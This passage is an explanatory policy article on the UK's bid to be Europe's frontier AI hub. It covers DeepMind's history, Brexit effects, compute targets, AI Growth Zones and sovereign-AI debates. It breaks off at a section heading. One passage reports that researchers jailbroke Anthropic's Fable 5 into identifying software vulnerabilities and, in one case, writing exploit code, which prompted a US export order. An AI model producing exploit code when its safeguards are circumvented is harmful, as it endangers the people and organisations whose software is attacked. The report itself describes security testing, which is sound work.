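# The UK's claim to be Europe's frontier AI hub after Brexit

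## 2010 to 2024: how the claim arose

British governments have presented the United Kingdom as Europe's leading country in artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the past decade, and more insistently since it left the European Union on 31 January 2020. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 set out a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower". In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. His government set up what is now the AI Security Institute around the time of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Europe as a whole trails the United States and China in advanced AI, and British governments have presented their country as the exception.

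Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text and solves problems well. The company then runs the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both stages need compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. In a policy paper on compute, the UK government calls it "the engine of the modern digital world".

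Europe trails the United States in both notable AI models and private AI investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 2 from the whole of Europe. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion of private investment that year, and European ones raised $20.9 billion. Chinese AI companies raised less than European ones, at $12.4 billion, but Stanford HAI warns that this figure leaves out Chinese state funds, which by one estimate had put $184 billion into AI companies by 2023.

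Whether Britain escapes the gap depends on the measure, and people who disagree about it often use different ones. Three tests help to distinguish these measures.

- **Location:** where do the researchers and engineers do the work?
- **Control:** who owns the laboratory, decides what it builds and can withhold the result?
- **Compute:** how much computing power stands on British soil?

A country can pass one test and fail the others. For example, a team in London may train its model on chips in Iowa for a parent company in California. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the activity happens. By their count, Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. They add that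 neither kind of link gives a government control, a caution that applies to everything below.

### DeepMind, from start-up to Google division

The British claim began mostly with DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Hassabis later recalled that many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. He had grown up in north London and taken a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. The company's early funding, however, came mostly from the American investor Peter Thiel, who provided £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843.

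In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Google bought the company the following month. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put the price at £400 million, Hodson at $600 million, and other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind had so little revenue that the deal fell below the thresholds for review by competition authorities. The National Security and Investment Act has since given British ministers the power to block foreign purchases on security grounds, but it applies only to deals completed from November 2020.

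The reported terms gave DeepMind considerable independence. It would stay in London and, Hodson wrote, operate as a separate entity from Google. According to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's reporting, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It also gave an ethics board sole control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build, meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. These details come from people familiar with the deal, and neither company has published the agreement. In the week of the sale, City AM described a simpler arrangement in which DeepMind would report to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google.

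For some years both descriptions could be true. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. By the location test alone, this was frontier work done in Britain, and no other European country had anything like it. DeepMind's presence also attracted other companies, including OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which chose London in 2023 for its first office abroad.

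DeepMind gradually lost its independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a legal structure of its own after years of negotiation. On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a US-headquartered group that The Next Web described as its internal rival. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, explained that one team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would move faster (Alba and Love, 2023). In a memo to staff, Hassabis promised breakthroughs and products "across Google and Alphabet", Google's parent company (Google DeepMind, 2023).

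London kept the headquarters, many researchers and, for the next three years, the chief executive. Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the unit in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google owned the unit, took the profits and supplied the chips. After 2023 it also set the research agenda much more directly, because the merged unit's main job was Gemini, the family of models Google builds into its products. The merger also made the location test harder to apply. DeepMind's earlier models were mostly made in London, but Gemini models come from teams in London, California and elsewhere, and there is no obvious way to divide a model among those places.

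### What Brexit changed

DeepMind had belonged to an American company for six years when Britain left the EU, and it stayed in Britain afterwards. Brexit changed the rules and funding that affected the laboratory, but several of those changes have since been partly reversed.

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. British ministers had no vote on it, and it does not govern AI sold only in Great Britain, where the government chose in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators. But the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A British developer with customers in Germany has therefore had to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and under the Act as passed in 2024 the European Commission could fine such developers from August 2026. Britain's freedom from the Act is much less useful to a frontier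 laboratory, which will want to sell everywhere, than to a company that sells only in Great Britain.

Exclusion from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme of about €95 billion, did more immediate damage. A dispute over Northern Ireland kept Britain out from 2021 to 2023. The British government paid for grants that its researchers had won but could not collect, though winners of European Research Council awards had to move to an eligible country to keep the award itself. Britain rejoined as an associate member on 1 January 2024, and the current programme runs to the end of 2027. British start-ups still cannot receive the European Innovation Council's equity investments in young technology companies.

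People blame Brexit slightly too much for Britain's limited role in European supercomputing. EuroHPC, the joint European programme that buys and runs large public supercomputers, began in 2018, when Britain was still an EU member, but Britain chose not to take part. It joined in May 2024, but only for the research that Horizon Europe pays for. Britain is not in Digital Europe, a separate EU programme that helps to buy newer machines. In October 2025 EuroHPC picked Britain as one of thirteen "antennas", sites that give local researchers and companies remote access to AI supercomputers elsewhere in Europe.

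Later still, in February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund is for building capacity inside the EU, so Britain has to fund its own.

Free movement between the UK and the EU ended on 1 January 2021. A researcher from Paris or Munich now needs a visa to take a job in London, as one from Toronto or Bangalore always did. The Global Talent visa, which opened in 2020, lets recognised researchers come without a job offer, but applicants pay large fees in advance. A company of Google's size can cover these fees, but they are a greater burden for universities, small start-ups and people deciding between London and a city where they need no visa.

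These changes mostly affect public research and young companies. Google DeepMind's frontier work depended on Google's budget both before and after Brexit.

### Five countries compared

The table compares Britain with France, Germany, the United States and China. The figures for models and investment come from Stanford HAI. The American and Chinese shares of compute are estimates from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and cover chips delivered since 2022. The European compute figure covers the whole continent and measures data-centre power. It comes from *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a scenario project.

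| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | $5.9 billion | part of Europe's roughly 5% |
| France | 1 | $4.4 billion | part of Europe's roughly 5% |
| Germany | none listed | $3.9 billion | part of Europe's roughly 5% |
| United States | 50 | $285.9 billion | 72% |
| China | 30 | $12.4 billion | about 10% |

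Britain's claim to lead Europe is strongest on investment. According to Stanford, British AI companies raised $34.1 billion between 2013 and 2025, slightly more than French and German companies combined, and in 2025 Britain had more newly funded AI companies (172) than China (161). The OECD, which counts only venture capital and uses a different method, puts British investment in 2025 at $13.8 billion, close to China's $13.9 billion and not far below the $15.8 billion for all 27 EU countries. That is more than double Stanford's figure for Britain, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Both sources put Britain far behind the United States, where investment was 48 times as high by Stanford's count and 14 times as high by the OECD's. Neither total includes Google's spending on its London laboratory, because money from a parent company is not a funding round.

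Compute is the weakest part of Britain's claim, though one popular statistic makes it look stronger. Stanford counts 523 data centres in Britain, against 449 in China and 322 in France. The count ignores their size, as Stanford's report cautions, and most data centres hold few or no AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest machines, puts Britain among the traditional supercomputing powers that "now play marginal roles". Europe 2031 projects that France, Norway and Germany, not Britain, will be the continent's three largest holders of compute by 2031.

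These shares measure only where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace chips to a country, so a Microsoft data centre in Wales would count as British. Epoch AI also found that five American companies, including Google, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Customers can rent many of these machines remotely, which helps a British start-up use chips in Texas but leaves it dependent on whoever owns them.

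### Whose model is Gemini?

The figure that looks worst for Britain, a single notable model in 2025, also depends most on how models are counted. Stanford takes its list from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation. Under the stated rule, a model belongs to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author affiliated with an institution based there, so a paper with authors in two countries can count for both.

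A Gemini paper with London authors evidently does not count for Britain, although that wording suggests it should count for both Britain and the United States. Stanford credits Google with twelve notable models in 2025 and files DeepMind's research under Google. The whole British total is one, so at least eleven of those twelve cannot have counted as British. The most likely explanation is that the database lists the institution as Google and classifies Google as American.

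Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) applies a different rule to different Epoch data. It covers models whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and assigns each model to a country by the location of its authors' primary organisation. That location is clear for most companies, but for Google DeepMind someone still has to decide whether the primary organisation is the laboratory in London or the company in California.

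Britain's total depends on how Stanford assigns Google's twelve models. If Stanford credited them all to Britain alone, the British total would rise from one to thirteen, or to twelve if the present one is already a Google model. The American total would fall from 50 to 38, assuming all twelve are counted there now. Britain would then rank third, far ahead of South Korea's five and France's one, but with less than half of China's thirty. If Stanford instead applied its double-counting rule to all twelve, Britain would have the same total and the United States would keep its 50. If every Google model is American, Britain has at most one, which would put it level with France.

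Crediting Britain with all twelve is too generous, because Google's total includes work by teams that never had anything to do with London. But if London deserved the credit for just four of them, Britain would have five and draw level with South Korea. A count of one seems clearly too low as a measure of where the work happens, but it is about right as a measure of control, because no British owner or minister can decide when Google releases Gemini, or to whom.

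### Mistral, the opposite case

France is home to Mistral AI, Europe's best-known independent AI laboratory, and Britain has no equivalent. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, the same month that Google absorbed DeepMind more fully. Mensch came from DeepMind's Paris office and the other two from Meta, so all three had trained at American-owned laboratories. Mistral has its headquarters in France, and its founders still run it. American venture capital funds hold shares, but the largest investor in its September 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

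Mistral's problem is its small size compared with the leading American developers. Epoch AI's estimates, which Stanford HAI reproduces, put its annualised revenue at about $400 million in early 2026, against $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. These figures are rough, but OpenAI's lead is around sixtyfold, too large for any plausible error to explain. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* still called Mistral "a competitive alternative" to American and Chinese models, which was fair relative to other European developers but generous relative to the frontier.

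Mistral also relied on outside computing power. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. France therefore passes the control test, but with a smaller company than DeepMind, which is much stronger and passes the location test for Britain but is not British-owned. DeepMind is more useful to a government that wants skilled jobs and a share in the newest research, while Mistral offers some protection against a foreign company or its government cutting off access, provided its models are good enough for the job.

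### The supercomputers Labour shelved

Public supercomputers were the only part of the compute problem that ministers could fix directly. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of Britain's first exascale computer, an £800 million machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The following month it promised another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of AI supercomputers for researchers and start-ups.

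Labour won the July 2024 election and at the start of August shelved two computing projects worth £1.3 billion in total, including a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the previous government had announced the projects without setting money aside for them. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. The government revived the supercomputer project in June 2025. It also kept an earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which funded Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller system, Dawn, in Cambridge.

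The cut was large by the standards of British public spending. The shelved projects were worth roughly as much as all the UK's public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, which Stanford HAI puts at $1.6 billion, more than three times Germany's total. But the money would not have put Britain at the frontier of training. Alphabet alone reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, roughly 55 times the value of the shelved projects. The cut hurt university groups and young companies, which had no US parent company to supply them with chips.

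## 2025: the Action Plan and the argument over compute

Labour won the July 2024 election, and within days the new government asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI. A few weeks later, it shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer. The government published Clifford's 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford also became chief AI adviser at 10 Downing Street, according to *Government opens formal bid process for AI Growth Zones* by techUK, the technology trade body.

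### A plan for national champions

Thirty of the recommendations are about foundations, meaning compute, data, skilled people and regulation. Another nineteen are about getting public services and businesses to use AI. The part on "homegrown AI" is the most ambitious but contains only one recommendation, the fiftieth. Clifford wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier by the end of the decade.

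Clifford argued that if AI kept progressing at the pace of the previous five years, it would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029, and the people who built the leading systems would also decide what values went into them. He doubted that private investors alone would pay for a new challenger to the leading companies in the next two or three years. He therefore recommended something like Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which steered money and other help towards chosen industries.

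The British version would be a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It could form joint ventures, invest in companies, find them sites and chips, open up valuable public data and help founders move to Britain. In return, the country would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over how the companies govern their AI. The government did set up the unit, with £500 million, which became the Sovereign AI Fund in 2026.

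Clifford never quite defined a national champion. He counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", though Google had owned it for eleven years, and he suggested that the unit might partner with companies already at the frontier. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, listed partnerships with the American company Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere as ways to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI, because they would keep those companies present and investing in the country. This is a stake only in the sense that the companies have a presence in Britain, since a London office gives ministers no say over what Anthropic builds.

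The UK government replied to Clifford on the day of publication and agreed to all but three of his recommendations. It partly agreed to create a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, and to ease immigration for graduates of leading AI universities. On the third, which called for copyright rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's, it pointed to a consultation it had already launched. Even where it agreed, the government did not always do what Clifford had asked. He wanted a ten-year investment commitment for compute, but the roadmap committed up to £2 billion and only as far as 2030.

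### Sovereign, domestic and international compute

Clifford sorted the compute Britain would need by who controls it and where it is located. Sovereign compute is what the public sector owns or can allocate, such as Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol. Domestic compute is in Britain but privately owned, such as a commercial data centre in an AI Growth Zone. International compute is abroad, and British researchers use it through agreements such as Britain's membership of EuroHPC.

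He set no proportions but expected sovereign compute to be "almost certainly" the smallest part. Most of the growth would therefore have to be domestic, and domestic compute passes the compute test but not the control test. The government can regulate a foreign-owned data centre, and the jobs and tax receipts stay in Britain, but the owner decides who can use the chips.

### How an AI Growth Zone is meant to work

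An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government helps private companies build very large data centres. Councils, developers and energy firms can propose sites. Under the rules in the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), a site needs at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, enough for two million homes, according to a government press release. It also needs 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028, enough water, the support of the local authority, and either planning permission or a credible plan to get it by 2028.

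Applicants had to prove they would have a power supply, with either a letter from the grid operator or a detailed plan to generate their own. Officials warned them that the government's ability to speed up a grid connection was "extremely limited". So in the first half of 2025 the scheme offered little to places that had not already solved the hardest problem, which was securing power.

The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), published in November, was meant to change this. Local councils would still decide most planning applications, but ministers promised national guidance giving the zones significant weight in planning decisions, £4.5 million of specialist advice and grants for councils, and more use of their own power to take over applications and decide them. A few very large projects go through a separate national process, which is supposed to take 18 months but often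 takes longer. The government said it would explore a 12-month limit.

DSIT planned to clear speculative projects out of the grid connection queue and give zones priority for the capacity this freed. Grid operators would also be able to reserve capacity for a zone at a specific connection point, and developers might build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company. The government estimated that the whole package could save up to five years. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) puts the usual wait at eight to ten years, particularly around London and the South East. Even with the full saving, a site that joined the queue at the end of 2025 would get power between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

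Private companies are supposed to pay for nearly all of this. A Delivery Unit inside DSIT gives them a single point of contact, and the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance may invest alongside them. From April 2027, some zones should also get cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the grid can carry south, so a data centre near them saves the system money, and the government wants to pass that saving on. It estimated the benefit at up to £80 million a year for a 500MW site. That figure is consistent with the Scottish discount if the site runs at about three quarters of its capacity.

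By January 2026 the government had designated five zones. All five get help with the grid, but the planning reforms cover England only and the discount depends on the region.

| Zone | Planning reforms for England | Maximum electricity discount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | yes | none |
| South Wales | no | none |
| North Wales | no | none |
| North East | yes | £14 per megawatt-hour |
| Lanarkshire | no | £24 per megawatt-hour |

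Only the North East gets both, and the two Welsh zones get neither, although the UK government has said it will work with the devolved governments on planning. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK to offer grid priority, discount electricity to AI Growth Zone* that techUK thought the November measures did not go far enough.

### What the compute targets require

Officials measure public supercomputers in exaFLOPs and data centres in gigawatts (GW). One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. "AI exaFLOPs" measure fast, low-precision arithmetic, which is why Bristol can have a machine with many of them while Edinburgh is still waiting for its first exascale computer. Gigawatts measure the electrical power the computing equipment can draw, and 1GW can run about a million high-end AI chips.

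The AI Research Resource grew from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic, largely because Isambard-AI opened in July 2025. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, a twentyfold increase in five years that would require capacity to double about every 14 months.

Clifford, who proposed the twentyfold target, expected a pound spent on chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing as before, so the expansion should cost only about two and a half times as much as the existing capacity. He also assumed that the compute AI requires would keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. On that assumption, even after the twentyfold expansion, public capacity would be some 50 times smaller relative to the frontier in 2030 than in 2025. Clifford described the expansion as having to "run to stand still",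 but it seems likely only to slow the relative decline in public capacity.

Public computing power is still valuable to scientists. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) reports that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built a model that detects disease from eye scans. They had to shrink the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128 because they were short of computing power and needed to keep the data secure. In one recent year, demand for a public cluster of AI chips exceeded supply by 350%. However, some of the new money will only replace old machines, because most of the public systems were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of the roadmap.

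In the roadmap, the UK government forecast that the country would need at least 6GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which it called a threefold increase. The 420 exaFLOPs of public capacity would draw only about 0.2GW, roughly a thirtieth of that, so private companies would have to provide nearly all of the 6GW.

How fast Britain would have to build depends on which existing capacity is counted. Its data centres had about 1.8GW in 2025, so reaching 6GW would mean adding 4.2GW, or growing by 27% a year. Five zones at the minimum size of 500MW would provide 2.5GW. But most of the existing capacity is for ordinary computing. By the annex's figures, only about 0.5GW was suited to AI, and reaching 6GW from there would take a twelvefold increase, or growth of 64% a year.

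The consultancy McKinsey produced the forecasts for DSIT, which called them preliminary. McKinsey's central estimate for 2030 was demand of 6.3GW and supply of 3.3GW, a shortfall of 3GW. But its year-by-year figures for medium supply growth add up to 5.3GW in 2030, which would cut the shortfall to 1GW. The 6.3GW covers all computing, not just AI. It also leaves out any large growth in training frontier models in Britain, so ministers who hoped for British champions in frontier AI had set a building target that assumed little frontier training.

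### The case against a British frontier model

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy that the former prime minister founded, made that assumption explicit on 29 July 2025, twelve days after the roadmap. Its paper *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* concluded that Britain "cannot and should not" compete to train frontier models. It noted that Britain had about 3% of the world's computing power, the 1.8GW in DSIT's annex, and that much of this was unsuited to AI. (The 3% covers data centres of every kind, so it is not comparable with Europe's 5% share of AI compute.) Industrial electricity cost four times as much as in the United States, and a new grid connection could take a decade.

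The institute compared three strategies. Britain could leave compute to the market and risk depending on other countries for it. It could spend more than £40 billion on a "shoot-for-the-moon" programme to build 15 to 30GW in five years, the only option that would let it train large frontier models. Or it could reform planning and energy so that companies built enough to reach 3 to 5GW within a decade, which was less than the government's own figure of 6GW. The institute preferred the third strategy because it would cost the government little and would let hospitals, businesses and the armed forces use AI widely, even if the models came from elsewhere.

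The electricity figure is easy to overrate, because DSIT's annex puts the cost of running a 1GW training centre in London only 13% above the cost in northern Virginia, at about £9.5 billion against £8.4 billion. A company that badly wanted to train in Britain could probably accept that difference. The ten-year wait for power and the lower costs in Spain and Norway, which are about the same as Virginia's, would be bigger obstacles.

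£40 billion looks much too low for the moonshot. The annex gives a price of up to £36,000 for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At a million chips per gigawatt, the chips for one gigawatt would cost up to £36 billion. Large buyers pay less, but even at half price the chips for 15GW would cost about £270 billion. The programme could only work if private investors paid for most of it, and they would be reluctant for reasons the institute itself gives in its account of British power and planning.

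None of this quite settles the argument with Clifford. The institute reasoned from Britain's shortage of compute, but a developer can train its models on chips on another continent with no harm to the result. Mistral, for instance, is based in Paris but trained its first model partly in Italy. A British-owned laboratory in London that rented chips in Texas or Norway would pass the location and control tests and fail only the compute test, but it would need enough money to train a model. The institute estimates that new frontier models already cost more than $1 billion to train and could cost as much as $100 billion by 2030, so the Sovereign AI unit's whole £500 million would not pay for one.

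Supporters of a British frontier laboratory can also use one of the institute's arguments against it. The institute wanted more compute in Britain partly because allies might keep scarce capacity for themselves in a crisis. But allies could withhold access to a model as easily as computing capacity, and chips in Lanarkshire would then be of little use to a hospital that relied on an American company's model. Britain could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which are usually somewhat behind the best. The institute's strategy would make that possible, but it would not put a British company at the frontier.

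Clifford's plan left some room for compromise, because he also hoped for champions in robotics and AI for science, where a company may not need a gigawatt of power. But he explicitly wanted frontier research on general-purpose models to take place in Britain too, and he and the institute disagreed about those models. Ministers later moved towards the institute's position on compute. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, said Britain should not try to compete with the two leading countries on the number or size of its data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

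The foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle, has given or pledged the Tony Blair Institute at least £257 million since 2021, according to the New Statesman. The institute says that Ellison is one of many funders, and the Brazilian news outlet Agência Pública quoted its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, as saying there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". The institute also sells corporate memberships from $25,000 a year, according to *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026).

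Oracle sells cloud computing, so it could well gain if Britain built more data centres and bought its models from American companies. That is a reason to check the institute's main claims, which hold up reasonably well. Its figures for British capacity and electricity prices match the government's own. Its case against frontier training would be stronger with a realistic price for the moonshot.

### Thirty-eight actions out of fifty

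In their January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), UK ministers said they had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. They credited the five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Isambard-AI was running, and supercomputer capacity at Cambridge was due to grow sixfold by the spring. Ministers admitted that the zones still had to move "from designation to delivery". City AM reported that month that only one of the four zones announced by then had begun preparing the ground.

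The count of 38 gives every recommendation the same weight. Publishing guidelines for government datasets counts as much as expanding public compute twentyfold, and the whole aim of homegrown frontier AI is only one of the fifty recommendations. The count also treats promises and results alike. Clifford recommended that the government "establish" Growth Zones, which ministers can do on paper years before any chips are running there.

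Feng Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, objected that the government was measuring money allocated and programmes launched rather than changes in Britain's growth. Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, thinks unclear liability and scattered data deter firms from using AI more than a lack of skills does, so a million training courses will do little for productivity. City AM pointed instead to how little public money had gone into the industry. It cited figures from the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies, showing that the government had supplied only about 2% of the £20.2 billion raised by leading British AI firms.

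A single year is too short to judge growth, and Li offers no figures of his own. But the government had a better measure than the count, at least for the part of the plan about using AI. According to official survey data in DSIT's annex, 21% of British businesses used AI in July 2025, up from 13% a year earlier. Much of that rise came before the plan's programmes had started.

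## January to July 2026: sovereign AI and dependence on the United States

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, whereas Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that look for security flaws in software.

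The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

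US officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same.

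The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with US officials to widen access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its most powerful models before release, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

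British users got no special treatment. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, relayed a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government had spent a weekend lobbying the White House and had "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that US officials were more likely to restore access for every country at once, and that they had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models, not to target Britain. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, citing Bloomberg, reported that a few companies, including Cisco, kept access to an earlier version called Mythos Preview, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency could not access it.

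The immediate loss was small because British customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models or those of other companies. The precedent mattered more. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 models later in June, reportedly at the US government's request, so the problem extended beyond Anthropic's dispute with Washington. Hazell (2026) concluded in *UK Sovereign AI* that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". Hazell works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, and the centre stands to benefit if ministers accept this argument.

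### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States gave British users no protection in June 2026. The two governments had signed it in September 2025, promising to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The signing took place during President Trump's state visit, when ministers also announced £150 billion of American investment. About £31 billion of that was to come from technology companies, mainly Microsoft (£22 billion) and Google (£5 billion).

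The deal was not legally binding, and the United States suspended work on it in December 2025 because of wider trade disagreements. In July 2026 Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) still described it as "reportedly, on ice". Britain had meanwhile kept its digital services tax and tightened its rules for online platforms, despite American pressure on both.

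Some companies invested without a working agreement between governments. Nvidia had promised £2 billion for British start-ups in September 2025, and by June 2026 the money was reaching London, Oxford, Cambridge and Manchester, according to Hazell. But American companies that invest in Britain are still subject to American export law.

### How much would Britain have to own?

British ministers wanted sovereign AI well before June, but they had not settled what it meant. On 9 February Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, told Parliament that American companies provided most frontier models and that Britain's approach was to secure access to the best ones (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The next day he told founders that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it (Narayan (2026), in *Minister Narayan AI speech at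 Founders Forum*).

By June he had settled on the view, which he set out at London Tech Week, that Britain did not need to own every layer of AI but needed enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that such leverage meant offering "technologies that no one else can live without", and named AI hardware as one of the most promising sectors (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

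Britain's leverage did not help it that month. Its strongest source of leverage is probably Arm, the Cambridge company whose technology is in many of the most advanced AI chips. But the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, and restricting Arm's exports over a three-day-old model would have damaged a British employer and started a much larger dispute with an ally. Leverage might still deter American officials if they considered British suppliers before acting. That deterrent would take years to build, and nobody would know whether it worked until the next order.

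Chatham House proposed, more concretely, that Britain should have enough computing power on its own soil to run the models that essential services depend on. Spare capacity would go to start-ups, universities and a set of technologies that Britain would share with other middle-sized powers.

On its own, this would not have kept Fable 5 running either. Because the order applied to people rather than places, a British user of a data centre in Lanarkshire would have lost access along with everyone else. Britain would also need a model that no foreign government could withdraw. It could develop one with allies such as France and Germany, which have the same problem and could share the cost.

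*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, defined the aim as preserving Britain's ability to make strategic choices about how it develops and uses AI, and concluded that government policy did not yet achieve it. The Bennett School (2025), the university's public policy school, argued that Britain should control infrastructure and data so that both British and foreign companies could build on them. Otherwise, it warned, Britain would repeat the "DeepMind pattern" of doing excellent research and then selling it abroad. In June 2026, control of the data could have made it easier for a hospital to switch from Fable 5, though probably to a weaker model.

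In January, the Tony Blair Institute had offered its own framework, called "Control, Steer, Depend", in which a government chooses which parts of AI to control, which to influence and which to get from others. The institute had argued in 2025 that Britain should not train frontier models, so those would presumably fall under "depend". That choice can still be sound after the June order, because depending on a supplier can be cheaper than replacing it, but any service that cannot stop for 18 days needs a fallback.

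Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wanted Britain to own the model itself. He told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", perhaps using data from the BBC and the Met Office. A US order could not have switched it off. But the Tony Blair Institute put the cost of training a new frontier model above $1 billion, so a model on Tarassenko's budget would almost certainly be far less capable than Fable 5. It might be good enough to summarise documents for a government department, but not to find flaws in a bank's software before an attacker does.

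A paper from the University of Surrey recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would directly address what happened in June and cost much less than developing a new model. But the guarantees would be hard to enforce. The Tech Prosperity Deal, also an agreement between governments, stalled within three months.

### The Sovereign AI Fund and its companies

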